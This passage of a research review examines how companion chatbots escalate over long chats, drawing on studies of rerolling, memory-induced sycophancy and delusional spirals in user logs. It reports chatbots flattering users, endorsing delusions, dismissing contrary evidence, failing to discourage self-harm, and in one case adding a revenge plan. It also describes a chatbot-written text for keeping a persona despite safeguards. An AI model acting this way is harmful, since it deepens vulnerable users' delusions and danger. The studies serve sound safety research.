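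Another participant estimated that the character's opening lines and introduction at first accounted for about 80% of its personality, and the conversation for 20%. After much gentle talk, the proportions had reversed and the companion was less likely to make discriminatory remarks. On a new account, though, the same character would make them again. The percentages are only an impression, but the return of the old behaviour suggests that the improvement came from the conversation's context and that the model itself hadn't learned anything.

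Many characters on Character.AI have little written description. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, found that only 33% of the characters they collected had a long description and only 4% had a definition, the field with the most room for detail. The rest are defined mostly by a greeting and a short tagline, so the replies a user keeps in the first few turns could strongly shape the character's personality.

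Some participants in Fan and colleagues' study found that corrections didn't last. One said that after backtracking alone, "you will have to backtrack again next time". Another found that the companion soon said something very unpleasant again. Backtracking removes a bad example but leaves the character description and the earlier chat unchanged, so the model is about as likely to produce the remark as before.

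Rejecting only the worst replies is also a weak form of selection. On the bell curve, a user who rejects the most offensive 5% of replies and accepts the rest lowers the average intensity by just 0.11 standard deviations, while one who always keeps the mildest of three lowers it by 0.85. Rejecting only the blandest 5% raises the average by the same 0.11. But people looking for excitement have a reason to reroll an average reply, while people trying to avoid offence don't. If most users behave this way, rerolls will usually push intensity up more than down, even if equal numbers of people want each.

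Users can also lose something they value when they delete part of a chat. One participant, who typically talked to a companion for about three months without a break, said that erasing conversations would destroy happy memories and the bond they had built. Another compared it to making a boyfriend forget several months together because of one thing he had said in anger. Such users may leave an offensive reply in the context because they don't want to lose the conversation around it. Swiping avoids this problem if they do it before the conversation moves on.

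Fan and colleagues recruited people who had already tried to correct a companion, so we can't use the six out of 20 who rerolled to estimate how common rerolling is among users in general. The researchers asked users how well they thought their methods worked in the short term, but didn't compare the companion's replies before and after a correction.

### Which way do most users choose?

In the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues analysed, Character.AI users complained far more often about too little sexual behaviour than about too much, and some swapped advice on getting around the filters. This suggests that users who wanted more sexual content are likely to keep the more explicit replies if they reroll.

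However, the posts are weak evidence of what users actually choose. Character.AI had restricted sexual content, so people who wanted more of it had a reason to complain, while satisfied users had less reason to post. Complaints about sexual content are also weak evidence about the other dimensions, since someone who swipes for a more passionate reply may reject a controlling one.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, analysed 22,374 discussions from Character.AI's main Reddit community and describe users as both performers and directors. Users act as directors when they reroll or edit. But these discussions, like the Reddit posts in the mafia-romance study, show only what users say about their chats, and Lee and Joseph's greetings show only how characters start a chat.

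None of these studies recorded the versions that users rejected, so they can't show whether people tend to keep more intense replies than they discard. The idea that rerolling raises intensity is inferred from the arithmetic and from assumptions about users' taste, not measured. If an app stored every version, researchers could measure the effect by scoring the intensity of each version and comparing the one the user kept with the average for that reply.

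## What does persistent memory add from one session to the next?

A user who regrets a jealous scene can open a new chat. Without persistent memory, the new context contains the character description but none of the old replies, so the chance of a reproach falls back to one in twenty. Persistent memory adds part of the old conversation to the new context, and how much it adds depends on what the app stores and when it retrieves it.

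### How a jealous scene gets into memory and back out

Most memory systems work in three steps, which Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, write roughly like this:

memories = Extract(past conversations)

relevant memories = Retrieve(new message, memories)

reply = Generate(new message, relevant memories)

The extractor is often a language model instructed to note anything worth remembering. If it leaves something out, the later steps can't recover it.

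Suppose the companion says, "I spent the whole weekend waiting for you," and the user answers, "Sorry, I should have texted you." The table shows what three common designs might do with this exchange, using invented examples of stored text.

| Design | What the app stores | What the model reads next weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | "User feels bad about not texting while she was away." | This line, at the start of every new chat |
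| Running summary | "The companion was hurt that the user didn't text. She apologised and they made up." | The latest version of the summary, which the app rewrites as the relationship goes on |
| Retrieval from past chats | The messages themselves, with an index for searching them | The reproach and the apology word for word, if the search finds them |

A saved fact works much like an extra line in the character description. Retrieval can bring back the companion's actual words, which then act as a few-shot example. The search usually selects old passages that resemble the new message, so it is most likely to return the jealous scene at a bad time, when the user mentions her friend again.

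Products combine these designs. ChatGPT stores the user's preferences and facts about them, and can also draw on past chats. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT may extract memories at every turn, whereas Claude does so at the end of a session. System prompts extracted by outsiders suggest that such assistants usually insert the same set of memories at the start of each conversation. SillyTavern, a role-play tool, can use summaries.

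The memory system's design also affects whose words carry over to later chats. A system that extracts mainly from the user's messages would keep her apology and drop the companion's complaint. The complaint would still influence later chats through the apology, just as it would influence the current chat if she deleted only the complaint.

### When a new chat isn't a fresh start

The illustrative model of rerolling can show what might happen if memory removes the reset between chats. In that model, with a carry-over (*c*) of 0.5, a user who always kept the most intense of three replies reached a ceiling of 1.7 standard deviations. Without memory, her next chat starts from zero again.

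Now suppose memory raises the companion's normal level in the next chat by a fraction *m* of the intensity that the last chat ended on. If *m* is 0.5, the second chat starts at 0.85 and ends at 2.55, and the third starts at about 1.3 and ends at about 3. Over many chats, the ceiling is

s / ((1 − c)(1 − m))

where *s* is the boost from choosing among versions, 0.85 in this case. That gives 3.4, twice the ceiling without memory. Recovery is slower too. If she stops rerolling at that point, the average intensity is still 1.7 throughout the next chat and 0.85 in the one after, because it now halves with each chat instead of each turn.

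The value of *m* is made up. One stored line may matter much less than twenty recent replies, and an app that stores only birthdays and favourite foods would have an *m* close to zero.

Interviews suggest that emotional material does return in practice. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One user, who mostly talked to general-purpose assistants, had deliberately started a new conversation and didn't want an earlier personal problem brought into it. Two days after a low mood, another was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked, "are you okay?" A third said the companion kept going back to a painful experience despite attempts to move on.

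None of these users reported that memory had made a companion more jealous or more sexual. Their accounts show only that a companion can bring up a user's mood after it has passed.

Memory can also preserve improvements, such as the gentler behaviour that one of Fan and colleagues' participants saw disappear on a new account.

### Memory made by hand

Users can carry a personality into a new chat even without a memory feature. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One participant, who repeatedly engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot, asked it for a ritual message that would maintain its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one that described the character as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed".

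The participant pasted this text into multiple conversations and revised it along the way. The chatbot eventually claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior" and told the participant, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding."

The text may simply have worked as a character description. A model told that it is holy and untamed will probably write as if it were, whatever happened in earlier chats. The revisions may also have worked like rerolls, if the participant kept the wording that produced the replies they wanted. The model had written the original text, so its own output became an instruction at the start of each new chat.

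This case shows that switching off an app's memory doesn't guarantee a reset if the user wants to keep the character. But it is only one case, known from a short summary, and it doesn't show how the chatbot would have behaved in those conversations without the text.

### What extraction leaves out

A memory is much shorter than the conversation it came from, so the extractor has to drop something. If it drops the fact that the user was joking, or that the companion disagreed with her, the memory can mislead the model in every later chat.

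*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called MIST, which uses 598 existing questions about science, medicine and moral dilemmas. For each question, one language model played a user with a plausible misconception and another played an assistant that kindly corrected it over up to four turns. The model under test then answered the question, given either the full chat or the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it.

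Sycophancy here means that a model that answered correctly without any context switched to the answer that matched the user's misconception. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model read before the question | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The full chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

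The other four models also became more sycophantic on the moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate, for example, rose from 1.6% with the full chat to 40.2% with Mem0.

In one dilemma, a mother thinks her baby may need a clean diaper. In the preceding chat, the simulated user agreed that timely changes matter for the baby's skin but still thought a short delay was fine. Mem0 saved a note that she was a busy mother who found it acceptable to wait if the baby wasn't crying. The note left out the assistant's correction and what she had agreed to, and the model switched to the wrong answer.

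To find the cause, Bensal and colleagues varied the text and the prompt around it separately. On the moral dilemmas, replacing the full chat with extracted notes raised sycophancy by 10 to 15 percentage points, depending on the prompt. Presenting the text as memories, instead of using a minimal prompt, produced a smaller increase of 4 to 9 points. A model may treat a "memory" about the user as a preference it should respect. Consistent with this, a warning that the notes might contain opinions or misconceptions reduced Mem0's sycophancy rate from 41% to 26.5%.

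Mem0's notes seem to have left out almost everything the assistant said. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the misconception and 42.1% when the assistant had challenged it. With Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant said, the rates were 24.8% and 15.7%.

When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with prose summaries of both sides of the conversation, the rate dropped to 12.8%, although the summaries were about as compressed as typical memory notes. A running summary may therefore preserve qualifiers better than a list of facts. But these summaries covered only short chats, and the researchers expect them to work less well as contradictory claims accumulate over a long history.

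### Taking something back

Extraction handled the user's own retractions much better. When the simulated user admitted the mistake after being challenged, Mem0's rate on the moral dilemmas fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. But these users were unusually clear, acknowledging that they had been wrong and then restating the correct view. Someone who ends a jealous scene with "haha, never mind" gives the extractor less to record.

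Preferences that change later in a conversation seem harder for some memory systems to handle. In one of the five tasks in *MemSyco-Bench*, a simulated user states a preference and later changes or withdraws it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference 16.3% of the time with the full dialogue in its context, 41.4% with Mem0 and 48.6% with LightMem. With the other five memory systems, the rate was between 22% and 25%, so the choice of design makes a large difference.

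Xiang and colleagues looked for the reason using a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. LightMem retrieved only the old preference in 71% of cases. A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new one in nearly all cases, yet the model answered correctly only 24% of the time. Better retrieval wouldn't fully solve this, since Qwen3-8B was right only 28% of the time even with the complete dialogue.

A companion app could have the same problem if a user enjoys a jealous storyline in March and tires of it in May. Its memory might then contain "likes it when the companion gets jealous" and "doesn't want jealousy any more". If the app retrieves both notes, the model has to work out which is current.

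None of these experiments tested whether extraction preserves the fact that something was pretend, but the format of some notes suggests that it could be lost. MemOS wrote dated entries, including one that on March 25 the user decided to take a few coins from their father's jar. A kidnapping scene recorded this way would look like an event in the user's life unless the extractor marked it as fiction.

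Guo and colleagues report related problems in users' stories. In one story, about two years had passed and the character's grades had improved, but the AI went back to writing the character as a poor student. Another user had to correct a romantic backstory the AI had invented. A companion might similarly become jealous again after the story had resolved its jealousy.

### Profiles and raw conversations

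In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied memory using real users' conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot whatever they would normally ask one. They sent an average of 90 messages each, all in one continuous conversation.

The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation, and with a memory profile extracted from that conversation.

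| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the conversation, in percentage points | Change with the memory profile, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Of the other two models, Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the conversation (+25 points) but not significantly so with the profile. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change with either. The effect therefore depends on the model, and developers may be able to train it away.

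The instructions may also explain part of the gap between profiles and conversations. Jain and colleagues gave the model the profiles along with an instruction to personalise its answer, and they suggest this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. Companion apps are also meant to give personalised replies, so the result may still apply to them, but it can't be attributed to extraction alone.

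*MemSyco-Bench* included a task in which a factual question followed a dialogue containing a user's mistaken belief. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the mistake 18.7% of the time with no history, 32.7% with the full dialogue and between 32% and 43% with the seven memory systems. Most of the increase came from the old conversation itself, unlike in MIST. One possible reason is that the assistant in the MIST chats had corrected the user, so the full chat included a correction that memory extraction could leave out.

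### Memories that turn up in the wrong place

*PersistBench* reports the most alarming figures, but its tests were designed to provoke failures. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and human reviewers then checked that the combinations were realistic. Each test gave the model 4 to 16 memories and one question. The researchers ran each test three times and counted it as a failure if any reply was bad.

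In 200 of the tests, the question called for a neutral answer but the memories contained a belief or a flattering view that the user held about themselves. The median failure rate across 18 models was 97.8%. Another 200 tests measured leakage, where a model brings a memory into an unrelated topic, and the median failure rate was 53%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both, at 59% and 4%. The tests are hard cases, so these percentages don't show how often an ordinary chat goes wrong.

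The memories contributed to the failures. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped memories between the leakage tests, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their original levels. Disabling memory also greatly reduced failures in the tests of biased beliefs.

In the leakage tests, memories about romantic relationships inappropriately influenced replies to questions about private thoughts 53% of the time, by a conservative estimate. This is the most direct evidence here that stored intimate details can surface where they don't belong. But a reply that needlessly mentions an ex would count as a failure even if the chatbot made no advance and put no pressure on the user.

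### From agreement to intimacy

MIST, *MemSyco-Bench* and Jain and colleagues' study mostly measure agreement with a false or biased view, so they are most relevant to a companion that endorses delusions. A chatbot that stores "User believes her neighbours are sending her signals" but not its replies questioning this could start the next chat more likely to agree with her.

These experiments don't measure jealousy, sexual pressure or threats. Jain and colleagues avoided dilemmas about romantic conflicts because they wanted situations that any of their students could have been in. To estimate *m* for jealousy, researchers could start two new chats that differ only in the note given to the model, "gets jealous when the user sees friends" or "likes hearing about the user's cooking", and compare how often it reproaches the user in each.

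Emotional notes can also be unreliable because the extractor often has to guess what the user feels. *FTA-Mem* (2026), which proposes a memory system for long emotional conversations, warns that over-interpreted memories may persist across sessions, particularly inferences about feelings, intentions and relationships. One of its sample memories records that a person has friends but feels they are too busy to talk, and labels this as present. The note could still be there months later, even if the feeling lasted only an evening. A companion that read it might treat the user as lonely and itself as their main company.

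Memory may also change what users disclose. Interviewees in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) described sharing more personal information over time as a companion's memory and steady presence made the relationship feel meaningful. That gives the app more intimate material to store and use in later sessions. Some interviewees also removed conversations from their chatbot's memory to change what it had stored about them. Removing memories, like rerolling replies, lets users select the companion they want, but the memories they keep affect every later session.

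### What users lose when a companion forgets

Many users want a companion to remember. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees felt more immersed when the companion remembered things, as if talking to a real person. Another valued a scene in which a character repeated an earlier gesture, putting the user's hand in his pocket, without mentioning that he remembered it. Users also complained when companions ignored information they had deliberately provided.

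Stricter memory systems lose some of the benefits of memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tried retrieving only memories that closely resembled the user's question. At the strictest setting, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and failures involving biased beliefs fell from 88% to 14%. But on questions where the model needed a memory to answer well, failures rose from 20% to 97%. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory cautiously, its performance on tasks that called for personalisation dropped by 13 to 21 percentage points.

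Caution about using memories can also make a companion less helpful when someone is upset. Guo and colleagues wrote instructions for a model to check whether a memory is still valid, welcome and useful before mentioning it. In one test, a user who couldn't sleep referred to "that thing", and the model had notes about two sources of stress, a delayed project and a lease renewal. Without the instructions, Grok 4.6 named both and offered to talk through whichever was troubling the user. With them, it replied that it couldn't guess and asked the user to identify the problem. Both language models that judged the replies preferred the one given without the instructions.

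Forgetting between sessions is most dangerous after a crisis. Suppose a user tells her companion on Monday that she wants to die, then opens a new chat on Thursday and asks for help with a farewell letter to her family. The request is alarming after Monday's conversation, but a model without that conversation in its context could take the letter to be about a move abroad. OpenAI's safety summaries address this kind of gap.

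What the app stores about Monday's conversation matters as much as whether it stores anything. A system that extracts mainly from the user's messages might record "User believes her family would be better off without her" and leave out the companion's disagreement and the helpline it suggested. On Thursday, a model that tends to agree with stored beliefs would treat her despair as a settled opinion.

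## In real long chats, who drives the escalation, the user or the chatbot?

The experiments with sums and code held the user's messages fixed to isolate the effect of a model's earlier replies. That can't be done in a live conversation, where the user may drive the escalation, the chatbot may, or each may push the other. The most detailed evidence comes from people who developed false beliefs, often along with a romance, while talking to general-purpose chatbots.

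### Echo or amplifier?

A chatbot that agrees with a user's belief that it has come to life may only be echoing someone who would have reached that belief without it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) takes this possibility seriously. Television and radio have long shaped what people's delusions are about without necessarily causing them. Contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so a chatbot that agreed may have left the user no worse off than one that argued.

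In the rival account, each side amplifies the other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that starts when a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot validates it. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable, sympathetic companion and writes the next message with more conviction. That message enters the context and makes another validating reply more likely.

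*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce one delusion. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to applying it to chatbots because in the classic cases a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close without the illness, and a chatbot doesn't have psychosis. It adds that the diagnoses of most people in the reported cases are unknown. The loop between user and chatbot doesn't depend on the analogy, though, and Dohnány and colleagues themselves use "belief" only as shorthand for the chatbot's part in it.

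To test whether such a loop could occur, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, using GPT-4o-mini for both sides. The simulated users had different levels of paranoia, and the chatbots had one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But a simulated user may be far more suggestible than a person. The researchers had also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the simulation doesn't show that a chatbot would do so unprompted.

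### What nineteen people's logs contain

Moore and colleagues collected chatbot logs from 19 people, including the user with the pasted personality text. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, while the longest had 5,067. Two people's logs make up nearly half of the material. Where the logs identify the model, about 81% of messages come from chats with GPT-4o and 12% from chats with GPT-5.

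Individual cases fit both accounts. One user gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence, so the theme clearly came from the user. Another came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, an idea that grew out of the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics. A third, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play one of the characters and fell in love after it wrote love letters. The user asked for the role-play, but the letters may have turned it into something else.

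The researchers defined 28 codes, such as "expresses romantic interest" or "endorses a delusion", and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, apply them to every message in the logs, using the three messages before it as context. Human raters checked 560 of the model's decisions, and the majority of raters agreed with the model 78% of the time. The model tended to apply codes too often. In the half of the sample drawn at random, it applied a code 49 times and the raters agreed with only 19, so many of the raw counts are probably too high.

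Accuracy also differed between codes. The raters confirmed 11 of the 12 chatbot messages flagged as romantic, but only 3 of the 10 flagged as encouraging violence. According to Moore and colleagues' summary of the published paper, when users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged violence in a third of cases and discouraged it in only a sixth. Because the raters confirmed so few of the violence flags, the true rate of encouragement could be a good deal lower.

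In some cases, the chatbot clearly contributes to the escalation. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge. The violent intention was his, but the chatbot treated his grievance as real and added a plan.

### Romance and the length of a conversation

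After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to do the same within the next three messages. Moore and colleagues call this "7.4x more likely", but the figure is an odds ratio, according to their chart's caption. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the chatbot normally had a 20% chance of a romantic reply, multiplying the odds by 7.4 would raise the chance to 65%, a little over three times as high. The odds that the chatbot would claim or imply sentience also rose, by a factor of 3.9.

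Even a threefold increase doesn't mean that the user's message caused the romantic reply. The comparison is with all messages, including those from conversations about physics or career advice. A romantic message from the user is a sign that the conversation is already romantic, and in such a conversation the chatbot's next message is likely to be romantic whatever the user has just written. Heavy users also distort the comparison. Romantic messages make up more than a fifth of all chatbot messages, but only 9% of those in the average participant's log.

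One passage in the paper reports romantic messages from users in all 19 logs, but another says that 15 of the 19 participants expressed romantic interest. The lower count probably includes only participants who sent at least five such messages, since a table in the appendix shows 15 who did. The summary of the published version also gives 15, which is the safer number because a single flagged message could easily be a labelling error.

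Romantic messages also predicted longer conversations. After a romantic message from either side, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average as it did after other messages at the same relative position. Romance may keep people talking, or it may take time to develop and so appear mostly in conversations that are long anyway.

The calculation can't distinguish these explanations. If *f* is the fraction of the conversation that is already over, then

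messages remaining = (1 − f) × total length

A message halfway through a 20-message chat has 10 messages after it, and one halfway through a 1,000-message chat has 500. Comparing messages at the same relative position is therefore the same as comparing the total lengths of their conversations. Suppose romance had no effect on how long people talked but never appeared before the 300th message. Romantic messages would then occur only in very long conversations, and the analysis would still show that they predict a longer remaining conversation.

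A third possibility is that some people both write long chats and seek romance. The analysis's margin of error accounts for the similarity between one person's messages, but the analysis doesn't compare each person only with themselves. It would help to compare two conversations by the same user, one romantic and one not, that had both reached, say, message 100, and see which went on longer. Even then, the user's mood that day could explain the difference, and only an experiment in which some chatbots declined to flirt could rule that out.

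### Four kinds of influence

Mehta and colleagues analysed 390,447 messages, almost the same set, to see in what order the delusional ones appeared. They counted a message as endorsing a delusion if it appeared to express belief in something impossible or highly implausible, and excluded jokes, metaphors and fiction. By this definition, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' endorsed a delusion. The label describes the message and isn't a diagnosis of its writer.

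Their statistical model assumes that each delusional message gives a push to later messages by both speakers, and that the push fades with time. There are four pathways, from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each speaker to themselves. For the chatbot, the model can be written as

log-odds of a delusional reply = baseline + influence of the user's messages + influence of its own earlier replies

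Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A matching equation covers the user, and the table gives the estimates. The half-life is the number of turns the influenced speaker takes before a message loses half its influence.

| Pathway | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average influence in the logs | Share of messages with influence above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
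| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 3.2% |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.8% |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 | 2.8% |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 | 25.8% |

Users have a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while a chatbot's effect on its own later replies is weaker at first but lasts much longer. For about a quarter of the messages the chatbots wrote, their own earlier replies multiplied the odds of a delusional message by more than seven. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has set it in motion.

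To test the echo account, they removed the pathway from chatbot to user and refitted the model. The full model predicted the data better, by far more than chance would explain. But with so many messages, even a small improvement can easily be statistically significant, and the log-likelihood, which measures overall fit, improved by only about 1%. The table's estimates imply that a single delusional reply raises the chance that an average user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%.

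### One delusional message, followed for six replies

The strengths in the table are hard to compare directly because, in the model, each influence fades once before it first takes effect. The user's influence on the chatbot shrinks to 22% of its previous value with every reply, so a strength of 5.68 adds only 1.25 to the log-odds of the next reply. The chatbot's influence on itself shrinks to 76%, so a strength of 1.25 adds 0.95.

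Suppose a user writes one delusional message, "I think I woke you up", and afterwards talks only about dinner and work. For a participant with average values, the chatbot's chance of endorsing a delusion starts at about 7%. The next table shows how that chance changes if the chatbot endorses that delusion in each of its first five replies.

| Reply | Influence of the user's message | Influence of the chatbot's own replies | Chance of endorsing the delusion |
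|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 1.68 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 2.24 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 2.66 | 52% |
| 6 | 0.00 | 2.99 | 60% |

By the third reply, the user's message has little effect on whether the chatbot endorses the idea. The influence of the chatbot's own replies keeps growing because each new endorsement comes before the effects of earlier ones have faded. If the chatbot had not endorsed the idea in its first reply, the chance of it doing so in its second would have been 9% instead of 21%, and would soon have returned to normal.

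Multiplying the probabilities in the table puts the chance of five endorsements in a row, without further help from the user, at about three in a thousand. The self-influence also has a ceiling of about 4, at which the chance of another endorsement is about 80%. On these estimates, the chatbot prolongs a delusional conversation, but an average streak eventually ends unless the user adds to it.

The same arithmetic helps to explain the large average for chatbot self-influence. Added up over all later turns, one delusional message contributes about 4.0 along the chatbot's own pathway and 3.0 along the user's own, which is not a huge difference. From user to chatbot the total is 1.6, and from chatbot to user 0.9. Message for message, then, users affect chatbots more than chatbots affect users. Chatbots have more influence on average because they produced delusional messages almost twice as often.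 If they had done so only as often as users, their average self-influence would have been about 0.6 instead of 1.09. (Their high rate is partly a result of the self-influence, so the two can't be fully separated.)

Mehta and colleagues recorded only whether a message endorsed a delusion, so a reply that hints at consciousness counts the same as one that announces a new god. Their analysis can show that delusional replies become more frequent and persist, but not that they become more extreme. The carry-over in the rerolling example concerns intensity, so these numbers don't measure it.

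### What else could produce this pattern?

The analysis relies on timing. If adding the chatbot's earlier messages to the user's own history improves predictions of the user's next message, statisticians say the chatbot's messages "Granger-cause" it. The name is misleading because something that affects both speakers can produce the same pattern. As Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, only an experiment could settle the matter, and inducing delusions on purpose would be unethical.

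The most obvious alternative explanation is a lasting topic. Suppose a conversation about the chatbot's awakening goes on for fifty turns, and the user mostly writes things like "What happened next?" or "Tell me more." The user isn't endorsing anything in these messages, so the statistical model attributes the chatbot's delusional replies to its own earlier ones. But the chatbot might just be responding to each message. The statistical model includes a baseline for each participant but not for each conversation, so it can't account for one person having some chats about cosmic revelations and others about recipes. A personality text pasted at the start of a chat would also look like self-influence, since it encourages the same kind of reply throughout.

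Self-influence has nearly the same half-life in users and chatbots, 2.40 and 2.52 turns, and similar strength. People and language models might happen to persist in a belief at the same rate, but the similarity gives some reason to suspect that a shared topic is keeping both of them on the subject.

The labelling may also add to the apparent influence. The labelling model received the three preceding messages, which in an ordinary exchange include the chatbot's previous reply. A line such as "Yes, and it's getting stronger" is delusional if the previous reply was about telepathy and harmless if it was about a coffee blend. Using this context makes sense, but it also makes neighbouring labels less independent. This can't explain the whole result, because the context includes only one earlier reply, while the chatbot's self-influence showed a measurable correlation over 17 of its messages.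 It could still inflate the estimated effect of one reply on the next.

Rerolling could hide the user's role. ChatGPT exports a conversation as a tree, with regenerated replies on separate branches, and Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch for analysis. If a user rerolled until the chatbot declared itself conscious, the analysis would miss the rerolls and attribute the declaration to the chatbot alone. But the exports still contain the discarded branches, so researchers could check whether the replies people keep are more intense than the ones they reject, which the studies of Character.AI users couldn't do.

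The sample is also selective. Everyone in it had reported harm, many came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Someone who raised a strange idea, got a sceptical answer and forgot about it would not be included. The logs can therefore suggest how a delusional conversation continues, but they can't show how often one begins or whether ordinary companion chats follow the same course. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through such episodes, many of them from the same support group. According to Moore and colleagues, the interviewees' accounts match the logs. That supports the record of what happened, but participants know no better than researchers what they would have believed without the chatbot.

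### The same conversations with a different chatbot

Researchers can replay logged chats to see how another chatbot would have replied, though not how the user would have responded to it. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 participants. The researchers had a different model reply to each user message, then restored the original reply before the next message, so the model's answers never altered the rest of the conversation. The table shows how often some of the models gave delusional replies and replies that expressed a personal or romantic bond.

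| Model | Delusional replies | Replies expressing a bond |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

All the models received the same user messages and the same earlier replies, yet their rates of delusional replies ranged from 11% to 70%. This counts against the idea that a chatbot can only reflect what the user brings. The low rates of the GPT-5.4 models show that a model can often avoid continuing a delusional conversation, at least when another model wrote the earlier replies. The test can't show whether the user would have calmed down in response, because the user's messages were fixed in advance.

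The original rates are unusually high because the researchers picked these excerpts for their harmful replies. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, did much better on a second attempt, but part of that improvement is due to chance, as in the filler test with inherited errors. The reruns also lacked the system instructions and stored memories that the original chatbot may have had, so they may underestimate how often models reply harmfully in actual use.

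*DelusionEval* also tested whether GPT-5.4 behaved worse when given more of the earlier conversation. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies when given only the short excerpts and in 41.1% when also given the 350 messages before them. For every 100 extra messages, delusional replies became about 4 percentage points more frequent and replies expressing a bond about 6 points more frequent, even after adjusting for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

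If the flywheel explanation were complete, and only a chatbot's delusional replies sustained further ones, extra context should have had little effect once the researchers had accounted for those replies. Something else in a long history must also contribute, perhaps the user's own messages, other kinds of reply such as flattery, or simply the amount of text. The extra messages changed all of these at once, so the result doesn't show which of them contributed.

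### Is sycophancy the right explanation?

Most explanations of delusional chats start with sycophancy. In its account of the study of the 19 logs, Stanford University (2026) partly blames chatbots "programmed to please and to validate". Dohnány and colleagues trace this to a common training method in which people rate a model's replies. People tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already think, so the model learns to give them whether or not they are true or good for the user. The chatbots in the logs fit that description, as they were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages.

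Mehta and colleagues argue that sycophancy covers only two of their four pathways, the chatbot mirroring the user and the user being persuaded by the chatbot. The largest average influence was a different pathway, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies. When a user starts to doubt a delusion, a chatbot that is only sycophantic should drop it as soon as the user does, while one that stays consistent with its earlier replies may keep defending it.

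At least one participant had the second experience. During conversations about AI sentience, this user brought up articles and acquaintances' opinions that contradicted the idea. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. If the chatbot had been agreeing with the user's latest message, it would have taken the articles seriously. Such dismissals were uncommon, however. The labelling model found them in about 3% of chatbot messages.

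Sycophancy may also account for some of what the analysis counts as self-influence. If a user writes "I love this, go on", the message doesn't endorse a delusion, so the statistical model doesn't count it as user influence, even though a chatbot that continues the story is doing what the user wants. The result is better evidence that delusional replies continue after the user's delusional messages stop than that sycophancy no longer matters.

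This still changes what safety tests should measure. Many tests present a chatbot with a deluded user and check whether the chatbot agrees. Mehta and colleagues recommend also testing whether it can recover after it has agreed, which a chatbot that always passes on its first reply might fail to do. They also note that other researchers are trying to make language models more self-consistent. Greater consistency usually improves a companion, but it could also make it harder to talk a character out of claiming to be conscious.

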